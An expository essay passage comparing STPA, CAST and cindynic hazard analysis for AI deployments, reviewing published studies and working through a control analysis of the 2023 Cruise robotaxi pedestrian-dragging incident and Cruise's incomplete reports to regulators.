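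The dissonance matrix for the imaginary hospital with five actors has 50 cells. Suppose two analysts each mark 10 cells as dangerous, and 5 of these are the same. They agree on those 5 and on the 35 cells that neither marked, so $p_o = 40/50 = 0.8$. Each marks a fifth of the cells, so the agreement expected by chance is $0.2 \times 0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.68$. Kappa is then $(0.8 - 0.68)/(1 - 0.68)$, or about 0.38. Although the analysts agree on 80% of all cells, they agree on only a third of the 15 cells that at least one of them marked.

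Low agreement need not make a method useless. If all 15 dangers are real, the hospital is better off for having hired both analysts. The overlap can even give a rough idea of what they both missed, using a technique that biologists use to count fish. If the second analyst found half of the first one's dangers (5 out of 10), she probably found about half of all the dangers there are. She found 10, so the total is about

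$$\frac{10 \times 10}{5} = 20,$$

and around five are still undiscovered. This assumes that the analysts worked independently and that every danger was equally easy to find. In practice some are easier to see than others, so both analysts tend to find the same ones and the estimate of 20 is likely to be too low.

Even perfect agreement between analysts would not show that they are right, since two people with the same training can miss the same problem, as the missing gas models at Bhopal suggest. To test whether what analysts mark is dangerous, researchers could collect records from organisations that later had a serious accident and from similar ones that did not, and remove anything that reveals the outcome. If there were ten of each, an analyst who picked out eight of the ten that had accidents, but also seven of the ten that did not, would barely be distinguishing between the two groups.

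## What trials on AI systems show

Researchers who already thought STPA was promising have applied it to particular AI systems and published what they found. These studies are demonstrations rather than tests. Nobody seems to have tested a hazard method on an AI system by hiding the outcome from the analysts. The studies do show what kinds of hazard analysts find in AI systems with STPA, how much access they need, and whom they tend to leave out.

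Four of these studies are detailed enough to compare. Besides the Dutch sepsis predictor, Rismani and colleagues analysed a text-to-image tool of the kind artists use to sketch scenes for a video, and software that learns how much insulin an artificial pancreas should give a diabetic patient. They drew on this work to write PHASE, a guide that adapts STPA to AI. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, studied an AI agent that does research inside the company that built it. Carlucci and colleagues studied a similar agent that writes code. They used STPA, FRAM and STECA, a method that looks for gaps in a written plan. Zhou and Chen adapted STPA to breaches of ethical principles and applied their version to a tool that shortlists job applicants.

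| Study | System | Main source of facts | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rismani and colleagues | Sepsis predictor, insulin software, text-to-image tools | Developers, artists and published papers | Nine control diagrams, three for each system |
| Mylius | Research agent inside an AI company | A published scenario | 18 hazards; four unsafe control actions in depth |
| Carlucci and colleagues | Coding agent inside an AI company | Public documents | Eight hazards; about 50 gaps in the public record; four patterns of gradual change |
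| Zhou and Chen | AI systems in general, with hiring as a case study | Ethical principles and user requirements | For transparency alone, eight losses and 11 hazards |

The numbers in the last column are not a basis for ranking the studies, because the analysts used "hazard" differently. Rismani and colleagues drew separate boundaries around data preparation, model development and use, so a mislabelled dataset counts as a hazard in their analysis. An analyst who drew one boundary around the whole hospital would call it a cause. Zhou and Chen list losing documentation about the data as a loss and failing to obtain it as the matching hazard, which are nearly the same thing. An analyst can also double the number of hazards by splitting each one in two.

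Other researchers are extending STPA in similar ways. *RL-STPA* (2026) adapts it to software that learns by trial and error, and *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies it to the ways people could lose control of an AI system.

### What the analysts found

One of the most useful findings in the sepsis case is that the training data may contain traces of what doctors already suspected. Rismani and colleagues list this among five hazards in preparing the data. The same problem made Epic's first sepsis model look more accurate than it was. When Rismani and colleagues did their analysis, the Dutch hospital was running its predictor in the background and clinicians were not using it for diagnosis, so the developers could still act on the warning. But other researchers found the problem in Epic's model by testing it, so STPA is not the only way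 to discover it.

Another finding depends more on looking at the whole deployment. A clinician may misunderstand an alert, order a blood test too late and miss an infection, even though someone who tested only the model could find its performance acceptable. Rismani and colleagues trace the mistake to three possible sources: the training data lacked cases like this one, the developers trained the model badly, or the clinician did not understand the alert. A different person would have to fix each problem, and more than one may be present.

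In the text-to-image case, the weakness was in how the company organised its work. A "responsible AI analyst", who reviews products for social harms, gives safety requirements for a dataset to the product managers, who pass them to the data scientists. The control diagram shows no feedback from the data scientists to the analyst, who may never learn whether the dataset met the requirements. The analyst may also have too little time to review the dataset before launch. A cindynic analyst would probably call this putting production ahead of safety, so the two methods can find the same problem.

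The most common unsafe control actions the team found in the three cases were ordinary malfunctions, such as an insulin pump that fails to release enough insulin. This failure can kill a patient, so it belongs in the analysis, but an engineer using FMEA would start with this kind of fault. The case for STPA therefore has to depend on the findings about people and organisations.

Using STPA, Mylius found a conflict between goals: staff responsible for responding to a security problem may delay the response because they are also under pressure to finish research. This counts against the worry that STPA will miss such conflicts. However, Mylius added to the method by looking for human and organisational causes as well as technical ones, and someone who kept to STPA's standard list of causes might not have found this conflict.

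Rismani et al. and Carlucci et al. both describe hazards that arise because AI systems change. A company can replace a model overnight while its safeguards still fit the old one. Slower changes can do similar damage. Carlucci et al. describe staff who relax several safeguards over months, each time for a sensible reason. Because the reasons are similar (the staff are busy, and the tool has worked well so far), the safeguards weaken together.

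Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that three independent checks each miss one dangerous error in ten. The probability that all three miss the same error is $0.1^3$, or one in 1,000. If work pressure raises each miss rate to three in ten, the probability becomes $0.3^3$, or 27 in 1,000. Tripling each check's miss rate therefore makes the whole system 27 times as likely to miss an error. The probability is higher still if the checks tend to miss the same errors.

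Carlucci and colleagues also found responsibilities that were not publicly assigned to anyone. For example, public documents from AI companies and the laws that apply to them call for assessments of catastrophic risk but do not say who in the company carries them out. They also name someone who can widen the use of a model but no one who can narrow it. In cindynic terms, this looks like diluted responsibility, but Carlucci and colleagues note that it may only be poor disclosure, since a company can have a person in charge without telling the public.

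### Whether the findings were new

Each team compared its results with a baseline, but most of the baselines were easy to beat. Mylius compared STPA with a published sketch of a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The sketch was not meant to be complete, so finding something missing from it proves little. Mylius acknowledges this and adds that other systematic methods might have found the same things.

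Carlucci and colleagues compared their findings with what tests of a model can show. Such tests cannot reveal that a company has put no one in charge of something, so STPA was bound to add findings. The comparison supports doing some analysis of the whole system, but it does not help in choosing between STPA, cindynics and a long conversation with an experienced engineer.

The best comparison came from Rismani and colleagues, who applied both FMEA and STPA to text-to-image tools. They concluded that STPA was more structured and better at finding hazards in how a company develops its products. This is plausible because FMEA starts from a system's parts. But the same researchers judged the results themselves and later wrote a guide to STPA. In a stronger study, people who did not know which method had produced each hazard would have judged the results.

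### What the analysis cost and who checked it

Contact with developers varied widely among the three PHASE cases. For the sepsis predictor, the lead author met a developer and a data scientist and worked mostly from a published paper. The insulin case involved monthly meetings with two researchers for eight months. The text-to-image case involved eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants. In all three cases, the PHASE researchers chose systems whose developers were willing to work with them, which an auditor cannot count on.

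The best figure for staff time comes from outside AI. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, used STPA to study the reliability of a service. If they worked half-time, the analysis took about five person-months. Had Google known earlier of the defects they found, it could probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That would be well worth the time, but it is a judgement in hindsight, and the engineers were studying their own company's software. An outsider studying a hospital would also have to arrange interviews, get permission to see records and learn how the wards work.

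The work also grows quickly with the size of the control structure. Mylius's model has at least 24 control actions, and STPA has four questions about each, so an analyst must answer at least 96 questions before looking for causes. Mylius therefore explored only four unsafe control actions in depth, and suggests that organisations concentrate on the losses they care about most.

Language models can take over some of this work. Carlucci and colleagues used one to suggest loss scenarios and another to sort the suggestions into groups. They warn that this can skew which scenarios people consider and does not guarantee a complete list. Models also produce long lists quickly, but the lists are no easier to check. A hospital that receives 400 plausible scenarios still needs someone who knows which ones could happen there.

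The weakest part of the studies was how they checked their findings. In the PHASE cases, the lead author compared the hazards with published research and consulted experts, and the co-authors reviewed each analysis. Ten people reviewed Mylius's paper, including John Thomas, who helped write the STPA manual. Such reviewers can catch mistakes in the method, but they cannot confirm that a hazard exists in a deployment they have never seen.

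Comparing hazards with published research also has the drawback of favouring familiar ones. A hazard that nobody has noticed before has no research to support it, even though it would be the most valuable thing the analyst could find.

Carlucci and colleagues report that they dropped two patterns, one because it was unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed and the other because it turned out to be ordinary software quality management. They say they have not confirmed the remaining patterns in practice. FRAM is meant to describe how people actually work, but they applied it to documents that describe how companies say they work. Observing staff at one company for a few days might have changed the results considerably.

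Mylius proposes a trial that would answer more of these questions. An AI company would assign one or two people to analyse a single threat, record their time, and compare the results with the hazards it already knew about. Someone who already works in system safety could learn the method in a few weeks. The company would then know how long the analysis took and which new hazards it identified, but would only find out later whether those hazards were real.

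### Whose losses and values the analysts recorded

The first step in STPA is to ask stakeholders what they value, but researchers differ in how seriously they take this step. All six losses in Mylius's analysis are losses to the AI company: intellectual property, productivity, reputation, money, legal compliance and the ability to operate. Mylius notes that a full analysis might include other stakeholders' losses, such as damage to national security.

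The omission in Zhou and Chen's study is more surprising, because the study is about ethics. They list seven stakeholder groups: suppliers of the AI system, two kinds of administrator, regulators, experts who check ethical claims, users, and the general public. "Users" are people who rely on the system to inform their decisions, so for a hiring tool they would be recruiters. Applicants are on the list only if they count as members of the public, and Zhou and Chen leave the public out of their map of who depends on whom. A company could therefore follow this process carefully without considering what rejected applicants need.

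In their transparency example, they consider what happens if the system gives a wrong explanation or none at all, and derive requirements such as showing the explanation next to the decision. The worked examples leave out timing, one of STPA's four types of problem, and this could matter. An applicant who gets a correct explanation after the employer has filled the job has received everything the example requires, but too late to challenge the decision.

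In PHASE, Rismani and colleagues tell the analyst to look for tensions between stakeholders' values. Their analysis of the sepsis predictor lists infants, parents, physicians, nurses, hospital managers and the research team as stakeholders, but it lists the values separately: health and safety, privacy, reputation, quality and efficiency. A reader can't tell who holds which value, or whether two people mean the same thing by it.

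In a hypothetical case, a mother has already lost a child to an infection, and a physician has seen antibiotics harm premature babies. Both would put the infant's health first, but she wants treatment at the slightest alarm and he wants to wait for more evidence. They share a value but disagree about which danger is greater, which in cindynics would be a difference in models. The list of values would include "patient health and safety" once and would not show this disagreement.

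The control diagrams also leave people out. The diagram for data preparation includes the data teams and the hospital's database manager but not clinicians or the staff who protect patients' privacy. The analysts left clinicians out even though one danger they identified at this stage was that the data team might not consult physicians.

Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that STPA does not capture how people make decisions together or influence one another socially, because it describes relationships as control and feedback. They also recommend that several analysts with different backgrounds compare their lists.

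### A language model in place of stakeholders

Because interviews are slow, auditors may want to have a language model play the stakeholders. In *Who Sees the Risk?*, Yadav, Gajcin and colleagues (2025) tried a version of this on three imaginary systems: one that decides whether a patient needs surgery, a self-driving car, and one that blocks bank transactions it classifies as fraudulent. They asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to name nine stakeholders for each system: three users, three people whom its decisions affect directly, and three whom they affect indirectly. For the medical system, the stakeholders included surgeons, nurses, patients and family members.

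The researchers put each stakeholder into a one-line description of the system, such as surgeons using the medical assistant, and reworded the line in six ways. An IBM tool that uses a language model then picked risks from a standard list for each wording. A risk counted for a stakeholder only if the tool picked it for every wording that yielded any risks. The researchers recorded a conflict when a risk counted for one stakeholder but not another.

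| System | Stakeholders | Risks | Conflicts | Conflict rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud detection | 8 | 30 | 20 | 67% |
| Self-driving car | 9 | 25 | 14 | 56% |
| Medical diagnosis | 9 | 47 | 10 | 21% |

(Fraud detection has eight stakeholders because the tool found no risks for the ninth.) Yadav and colleagues conclude that stakeholders' roles strongly affect how they see risk. The experiment cannot show this, because no surgeon or patient took part. The model was not asked for a surgeon's opinion either. The tool received a sentence that mentioned surgeons and listed the risks of the system described in that sentence. The table measures how much the list changes when the description mentions a different role.

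The conflict rates also depend heavily on how consistent the tool is. Imagine nine stakeholders who are identical in every way, and a tool that picks a certain risk with probability $q$ each time it reads a description. The risk counts for a stakeholder only if the tool picks it all six times, which has a probability of $q^6$. If the readings are independent, the probability of a conflict among the nine is

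$$1 - (q^6)^9 - (1 - q^6)^9.$$

For $q = 0.99$ this is about 42%, and for $q = 0.9$ it is over 99%. A tool that picks the same risk nine times out of ten would therefore almost always report a conflict among stakeholders who do not differ. This calculation is not in the paper, and the true effect is probably smaller because real answers to similar sentences are unlikely to be independent. Yadav and colleagues adopted the strict rule to remove unstable answers, but it can also make instability look like disagreement. They could measure the effect by running the same stakeholder nine times and counting the reported conflicts.

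The low rate for medical diagnosis is hard to interpret for a similar reason. The total of 47 includes every risk that the tool picked for any wording. A risk it picked only once did not count for any stakeholder, and the rules treat this as agreement. The rate may therefore be low simply because the model's answers about medicine were more scattered.

Yadav and colleagues say that invented stakeholders may not capture how complex and unpredictable real situations are. A model can produce a plausible nurse from what people have written about nurses, but a real nurse knows things about her ward that nobody has written down, including which rules people ignore. A real nurse can also notice things that are not in any description of the job, such as the catheter Adam Hart noticed in Nevada.

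The experiment's method for finding disagreements could still help an interviewer. The researchers had software give reasons for and against each judgement, then looked for pairs of stakeholders who used the same reason in opposite ways. For instance, one might see no risk because a person reviews every decision, while another sees a risk despite that review. In cindynics this would be a difference in models, since both know about the review but disagree about whether it works. An interviewer could ask real staff whether it does, and might learn that nobody has had time to do the reviews.

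### Evidence from real people

The disputes at Duke and UC Davis showed that people around real AI systems differ, and other research suggests that such differences also occur outside hospitals. *AI on the Front Lines*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes a difference over goals. Developers need the people who will use an AI tool to sort out inconsistent data and check the tool's output, but senior managers or others may get most of the benefit, so users may have little reason to do this work well. If they rush it, the tool learns from bad data, and the difference in goals could plausibly lead to a loss.

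Dolata and Crowston, in *Making sense of AI systems development*, studied projects in which IBM and its client companies built systems with IBM's Watson software. Many of the projects were much harder than either side had expected, and the people involved struggled to work out what the technology, the data and even the project itself meant. This is a problem for any method that records what each actor believes. An interviewer filling in a grid will usually get an answer when asking about an actor's model of the system, but the person may have formed that view during the interview and may soon change it.

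Interviews are a good way to discover that a view exists. For *Understanding the integration of artificial intelligence in healthcare organisations and systems*, Alami, Lehoux and colleagues interviewed 29 people, including managers and clinicians, about AI at a leading Canadian academic hospital. If a tenth of the people at a hospital hold a certain view, the chance that at least one of 29 randomly chosen people holds it is $1 - 0.9^{29}$, or about 95%. For a view that only 2% hold, the chance is about 44%. Interviewers rarely choose people at random, and people don't always say what they think, but 29 interviews should reveal most of the common views, though not precisely how common each one is. The interviews also covered many AI technologies at once, so the study describes a hospital's experience of AI more than stakeholders' differences over a single deployment.

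A survey can measure a difference once interviewers know what to ask. Suppose a hospital asks 40 nurses and 20 managers whether staff must follow a sepsis alert, and 24 nurses (60%) and 4 managers (20%) say yes. The difference is 40 percentage points, but with samples this small, the usual margin of error is about 23 points either way. The two groups almost certainly differ, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 17 to 63 points.

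Treating a profession as one actor can hide disagreement within it. In the same data, a randomly chosen nurse and manager give different answers 56% of the time, and two randomly chosen nurses differ 49% of the time. A grid with a single entry for "nurses" would show the difference between nurses and managers but hide the disagreement among nurses. That disagreement could be the more dangerous of the two at a shift change, when a nurse who treats the alert as advice hands a patient over to one who treats it as an order.

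A survey question like this shows that people disagree but not why. *Why They Disagree* (2025) offers a way to find out, although it deals with public arguments about AI risk rather than a deployment. It breaks each person's argument into premises, labels them as claims about facts or about causes, and looks for the earliest points where two people disagree. When it compares the AI pessimist Eliezer Yudkowsky with a critic of such fears, one of these points is whether the pessimists' arguments make any testable claims. An auditor could compare a nurse's and a manager's arguments in the same way. Disagreements about facts belong under data in the cindynic grid, and those about causes belong under models.

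None of these measurements shows that a difference is dangerous. Nurses and managers in a survey might disagree most strongly about whether the hospital should have bought the software, which may affect only morale, while a slight disagreement about who can cancel an alert could lead to a patient's death.

### The missing cindynic studies

Searches in English and French have turned up no published cindynic analysis of an AI deployment. One may still exist, since work on cindynics is hard to find with ordinary search tools and consultants do not always publish what they write for clients. If one does, it has had little influence on research about AI.

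The most closely related papers use similar ideas but not the method. *Recognizing nurse stakeholder dissonance as a critical determinant of patient safety* deals with new information technology in hospitals and with stakeholders whose needs, wants and desires conflict. Its title resembles the language of cindynics, but the paper comes from human factors engineering and covers health technology in general, not AI. Mirbabaie traces problems with AI to mismatches between the technology and the social system around it, and builds a diagnostic tool on this idea. The tool is based on a review of earlier research, and other researchers have yet to test it on real deployments.

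The field of cindynics is small, and its supporters may not have got round to studying AI, so the lack of studies does not show that the method would fail there. Every cindynic grid for an AI system, including the one for the imaginary hospital, is therefore an illustration of what an analyst might find. An organisation choosing a method today can draw on a handful of imperfect demonstrations of STPA but none of cindynics.

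The Dutch sepsis predictor would be a good place to start, because an STPA of it already lists the stakeholders and the hazards the analysts found. A second team could interview the parents, nurses, physicians and developers, fill in a grid for each, and count the plausible hazards that the first analysis missed. The team should record its hours and not read the STPA until it has finished.

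## The Cruise robotaxi collision of October 2023: the record and a control analysis

Until somebody runs such a trial, an accident with a full public record allows a rougher comparison. On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi from Cruise, a General Motors (GM) subsidiary, ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). Investigators later published their findings on the car's software and on what Cruise told its regulators. The accident involved both a software failure, which suits STPA and CAST, and a dispute over disclosure, which suits cindynics, so neither approach has an obvious advantage.

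Most of the facts come from a report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. The law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote it for the boards of Cruise and GM after reviewing more than 205,000 documents and interviewing 88 current or former employees and contractors, but no regulators. Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired, wrote the technical annex. Stanford CIS (2024) points out that the annex is heavily redacted and that Exponent is known for working with defendants. Koopman (2024), an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, merges the timelines of the two documents in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* and draws safety lessons that both firms left out of their scope. He advises readers to assume that both documents present Cruise as favourably as possible.

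### From the first impact to the final stop

The robotaxi had no passengers and no safety driver. At about 9.29 pm it was waiting at a red light beside a human-driven Nissan. When the light turned green, both cars set off across the intersection. On the far side, a woman was crossing against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She passed through the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the robotaxi, and the Nissan's driver fled.

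The figures in the table are Exponent's, except for the two earliest speeds, which Koopman read from a graph.

| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event | Robotaxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | Woman steps into the crosswalk | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane | 13.5 mph |
| −2.9 | Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane | 18.4 mph |
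| −0.25 | Software commands braking and steering | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | Front bumper hits her | 18.6 mph |
| +0.23 | Left front wheel runs over her | Slowing |
| +1.78 | Robotaxi stops | 0 |
| +1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her | Up to 7.7 mph |
| +5.8 | Mismatched wheel speeds trigger a stop | Slowing |
| +8.8 | Robotaxi stops for good | 0 |

The robotaxi more than doubled its speed while the woman was in its lane, because its software correctly predicted that she would be gone by the time the car arrived. Koopman still considers the acceleration inconsistent with California's road rules, under which drivers should slow down or otherwise protect a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

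It is less clear whether the robotaxi could have avoided hitting her. Exponent calculated that it would have stopped in time if the software had called for braking at least 0.78 seconds before the impact, which is when she landed in the lane. The software called for braking 0.53 seconds after she landed. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. But the software had been tracking both the woman and the Nissan, and it did not account for a possible collision between them, even though their predicted paths were already consistent with one 4.8 seconds before the impact. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did. If the software had treated that first collision as a reason to brake, it would have had $2.9 - 0.78 = 2.12$ seconds in which to start. Exponent nevertheless says in its summary that the robotaxi's impact may have been unavoidable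 even if the software had reacted to the Nissan's, which is hard to reconcile with its own braking figure.

The robotaxi dragged the woman because its software made the car pull over after hitting her. The software chose its response to a collision partly by which side of the car had been hit. A frontal impact with a person called for an emergency stop, while a side impact allowed the car to pull over to the outermost lane. The software located the impact using tracking data from the moment before it, when the woman was mostly hidden from the lidar, the laser sensors that measure distance. Only her raised leg was in view, bent towards the next lane, so the software recorded a side impact. The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane and had no need to pull over, but the edge of that lane was mislabelled on its map. The software therefore commanded a pull-over, and the car stood still for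 only 0.05 seconds before moving again.

A side camera captured the woman's feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. The car stopped after 20 feet because her body was resisting its movement and one wheel was turning at a different rate from the others. Otherwise, according to Quinn Emanuel, it might have continued for up to 100 feet to find a place to pull over. The woman survived with severe injuries (Koopman, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, 2024).

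Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the incident. As with the Mars Polar Lander, the software followed its designers' specification in a situation they had not planned for.

### What Cruise knew and what regulators learned

Some people working for Cruise had evidence of the dragging almost at once. Remote assistance contractors in Arizona connected to the car within about five seconds of the impact. According to notes of later interviews, one of them saw the woman flung onto the bonnet and said you could "see and hear the bumps". Another saw the car already pulling over. At the scene, a contractor took more than 100 photos and videos and noticed blood and skin two to three car lengths from where the car had stopped. He followed instructions to take his phone to a Cruise building instead of posting the pictures in the usual channel, and he believed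 the instructions were meant to protect the woman's privacy.

Quinn Emanuel found no conclusive evidence that any of this reached Cruise's employees that night, apart from the contractor's pictures. Senior managers had a 14-second video that showed the Nissan hitting the woman but not the dragging. Early news reports blamed the robotaxi and left out the Nissan, so the managers concentrated on correcting them. The full 45-second video was ready at 2.14 am, but Cruise's system did not notify anyone until it had processed the rest of the car's data, at 6.28 am.

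Meanwhile, an engineer had worked out from the remote assistance data that the car had moved with the woman underneath. He posted this at 3.45 am in a channel with 77 employees. Managers discussed it at meetings at 6 am and 6.45 am. More than 100 employees had been told by the time the briefings for officials began.

For those briefings, Cruise planned to play the full video and wait for questions. The same engineer played it at each meeting from his home computer, which had connection problems in at least the first three. Nobody from Cruise brought up the dragging. As the table shows, whether attendees learned of it was largely a matter of chance.

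| Audience | First briefing, 3 October | When it got or saw the full video |
|---|---|---|
| Mayor's office | Video played with connection problems; no discussion of the dragging | 3 October, perhaps not clearly |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator | 10.30 am; video kept cutting out | 3 October, 1.40 pm |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars | 11.30 am; the two sides disagree about what it saw | 13 October |
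| California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses paid rides | About 12.30 pm, by telephone; no mention of the dragging | 19 October |
| City transport, police and fire officials | 3.30 pm; video worked | 3 October, at the meeting |

The city officials watched the video up to half a dozen times. They asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath it, and Cruise's staff confirmed that it was.

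The California DMV (2023) wrote in its suspension order that the footage it saw ended with the car's initial stop, and that it learned of the later movement from another government agency. Most of the Cruise employees at that meeting remembered playing the full video, although one agreed with the DMV. A forensic check of the engineer's computer was inconclusive. Quinn Emanuel thought it more likely that Cruise had played the full video, but did not think the question mattered, because either way Cruise had not told the DMV about the dragging.

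Waiting for questions was an especially weak plan with NHTSA, because the agency had emailed Cruise before the meeting to ask how the car had behaved "following impact" and whether the software or remote staff could tell that a pedestrian was trapped. NHTSA's rules also require a written account of what happened before, during and after a crash. Cruise's first report, which it filed within a day, omitted the dragging. The paralegal who drafted it did not know about the dragging, and the people who reviewed the draft did not add it.

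For the next report, the paralegal asked colleagues whether there was any update on the accident, and on the woman in particular. One replied that there was no news, meaning her medical condition. The paralegal took this as an answer to both questions and wrote that there were no updates. Cruise finally described the movement in its third report, on 3 November, after GM had pressed for a fuller account. (Koopman gives slightly different dates for the second and third reports.)

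### The consequences

On 24 October the California DMV suspended both Cruise's deployment permit and its driverless testing permit (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). Cruise then paused driverless operations everywhere and recalled the driving systems of 950 vehicles to change how the vehicles behave after a collision. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned. Nine other executives lost their jobs, and Cruise laid off 24% of its employees (Axios, *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident*, 2024).

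On 30 September 2024, NHTSA announced a settlement that required Cruise to pay $1.5 million, submit regular reports and meet the agency every quarter, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Penalized Over Incomplete Reports on Robotaxi Crash*. Cruise maintained that it had conducted a reasonable review in good faith, the Products Liability Law Reporter notes. In November it agreed to pay another $500,000 under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, bringing the federal total to $2 million (Claims Journal, 2024). It had also offered the CPUC $75,000 in January.

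In January 2024 Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish any intent to mislead regulators. But according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the criminal charge behind the November agreement was that Cruise had given NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. A company may settle to avoid a trial, but Cruise's admission in the agreement probably deserves more weight than the finding of a law firm that Cruise and GM had hired.

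GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024. NHTSA investigated how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians and identified five pedestrian collisions, three of which caused injuries. It closed the investigation, citing the recall and the end of Cruise's operations.

### The control structure and its failures

The following CAST analysis is an illustration based on these facts, not a published study, though several of its points come from Koopman. The main loss is the woman's injury, and two hazards matter:

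- H-1: A robotaxi moves while a person is under it or caught against it.
- H-2: Robotaxis that can drag a person in this way keep driving on public roads.

The regulators' lack of information is one reason why H-2 could continue, not a separate hazard.

| Controller | Commands sent down | Feedback sent up | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving software | Steer, brake, pull over | Lidar, cameras, wheel speeds, map | Placed the woman beside the car |
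| Remote assistance staff | Hold the car in place | Video and sound from the car | Connected after the car had started to move |
| Incident team | Rate the accident, call in staff | Accounts from remote staff, photos, car data | Treated the accident as minor for nearly two hours |
| Senior managers | Ground the fleet, approve statements | Engineers' analysis, internal meetings | Kept the fleet running and did not correct the briefings |
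| Regulators | Grant or suspend permits, demand data | Briefings, written reports, video | Did not hear about the dragging from Cruise on the first morning |

GM belongs above Cruise's managers in the control hierarchy because it owned about 79% of the company, although Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise largely ran itself. GM's pressure for a complete third report was a command, and it succeeded, but a month late.

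The driving software's unsafe control action was to command a pull-over when a person was under the car [H-1]. Its process model wrongly showed that the impact was on the side and that the car was not yet in the outermost lane. Correcting either error would probably have kept the car still. The software had the woman's position wrong because the lidar had a blind spot close to the car, and it had the lane wrong because of the map.

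The decision rule was also flawed, because it let the car move after hitting what might be a person without anyone checking where that person was. The software relied on a single estimate of the person's location. Exponent did not blame the software's trouble in recognising the woman as a pedestrian, because after a collision the software treated every object that was not a vehicle as a possible person. Exponent acknowledges that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving on.

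CAST requires an explanation of why the rule made sense to its designers. The public record does not contain one, but Koopman suggests a plausible motive. Cruise's cars had repeatedly blocked streets and emergency vehicles, and critics wanted them out of the way. Engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for the stop that such a car makes when it cannot continue its trip. Koopman objects to the term because pulling over is not necessarily the least risky option.

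The remote staff could have done little to prevent the dragging. If they connected five seconds after the impact, the car moved for less than four more seconds, and an operator would have had to understand the scene from slightly delayed video and stop the car in that time.

**The decision to keep driving.** Shortly after noon on 3 October, Cruise's safety and engineering teams asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a quick fix. Vogt and the chief operating officer decided the data did not justify it, given the cars' overall safety record. Vogt called the accident an "edge case". The unsafe control action was that *managers did not ground the fleet when its cars could drag a person* [H-2]. Cruise's driverless cars stayed on California's roads for another three weeks.

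Cruise's managers had some reason to keep the fleet running. Cruise described the accident as its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles, and a company that stopped its fleet after every unusual event would not have much of a service. But one injury is too few to estimate the injury rate with any precision. By a standard calculation for rare events, one injury in five million miles is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about one in 900,000 miles and one in 200 million. The data were too thin to show either that stopping was necessary or that continuing was safe.

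Vogt's label also conflated the collision with the defect. Other cars rarely throw people into a robotaxi's path, but the defect concerned what the robotaxi did once a person was underneath it, and people can end up there in other ways, such as by tripping or falling off a bicycle.

**Missing feedback.** The DMV left Cruise's permits in force for three weeks after the accident. For the first part of that time, it did not know that the car had dragged the pedestrian, although more than 100 Cruise employees did. Information about the dragging passed through several people, any of whom could have failed to pass it on. The remote staff saw the movement, but there is no sign that Cruise interviewed them before 10 October. The incident team first rated the accident as minor, apparently because of how the remote staff had described it. Some of the people who briefed officials had not heard about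 the dragging, and the briefings relied on one engineer's internet connection.

Quinn Emanuel's explanation is that nobody was in charge. Different employees attended different meetings, and no senior manager brought them together afterwards to compare what they had told each regulator. A better video link would not have fixed this structural flaw.

### Four constraints, and what an STPA could have found beforehand

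The analysis leads to four safety constraints:

- SC-1: After hitting anything that may be a person, a robotaxi must not move until a human has confirmed that nobody is under it or caught against it.
- SC-2: Remote staff who see signs of an injury must immediately call the emergency services and tell the incident team everything the car did.
- SC-3: After a serious injury, managers must keep similar cars off the road until engineers have shown that they will not repeat the dangerous behaviour.
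- SC-4: Each regulator must receive the complete recording and a written account of all the car's movements within hours, and any correction the same day.

An STPA could very probably have produced SC-1 before the accident. "Pull over" was one of the software's commands, and an analyst would have tested it against the four standard types of problem:

| Type | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Withheld | The car does not pull over when it is blocking a fire engine |
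| Given | The car pulls over when a person is under it |
| Mistimed | The car pulls over before anyone has checked what it hit |
| Wrong duration | The car keeps pulling over after something has caught against a wheel |

An STPA would start with a person already under the car, however she got there, so the analyst would not have to foresee the Nissan's part in the collision. This matters because, as Koopman recounts, Cruise's staff used terms such as "insane hypothetical" when they discussed whether the software could have tracked a pedestrian through such a collision. They had a point, since few people would have predicted the sequence of events. To find the cause, the analyst would also have needed to know where the sensors had blind spots, which Cruise's engineers presumably knew.

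The right row is easy to write after the accident, but a real STPA of a robotaxi would contain hundreds of rows, and the team could have found this one and given it a low priority. The team could also have trusted the software to tell a frontal impact from a side impact, and so judged the existing design an adequate safeguard.

SC-1 was at least technically feasible. Within a month of the accident, Cruise reported that it had developed a software update that would have kept the car still. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* proposes either waiting for remote confirmation, as in SC-1, or keeping a safety driver in the car. However, a waiting car can block an ambulance. If a hypothetical fleet had 100 such collisions a year and each check took two minutes, its cars would block a lane for a total of 200 minutes a year. That seems acceptable if it prevents even one dragging,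 but the remote centre would need enough staff to answer quickly.

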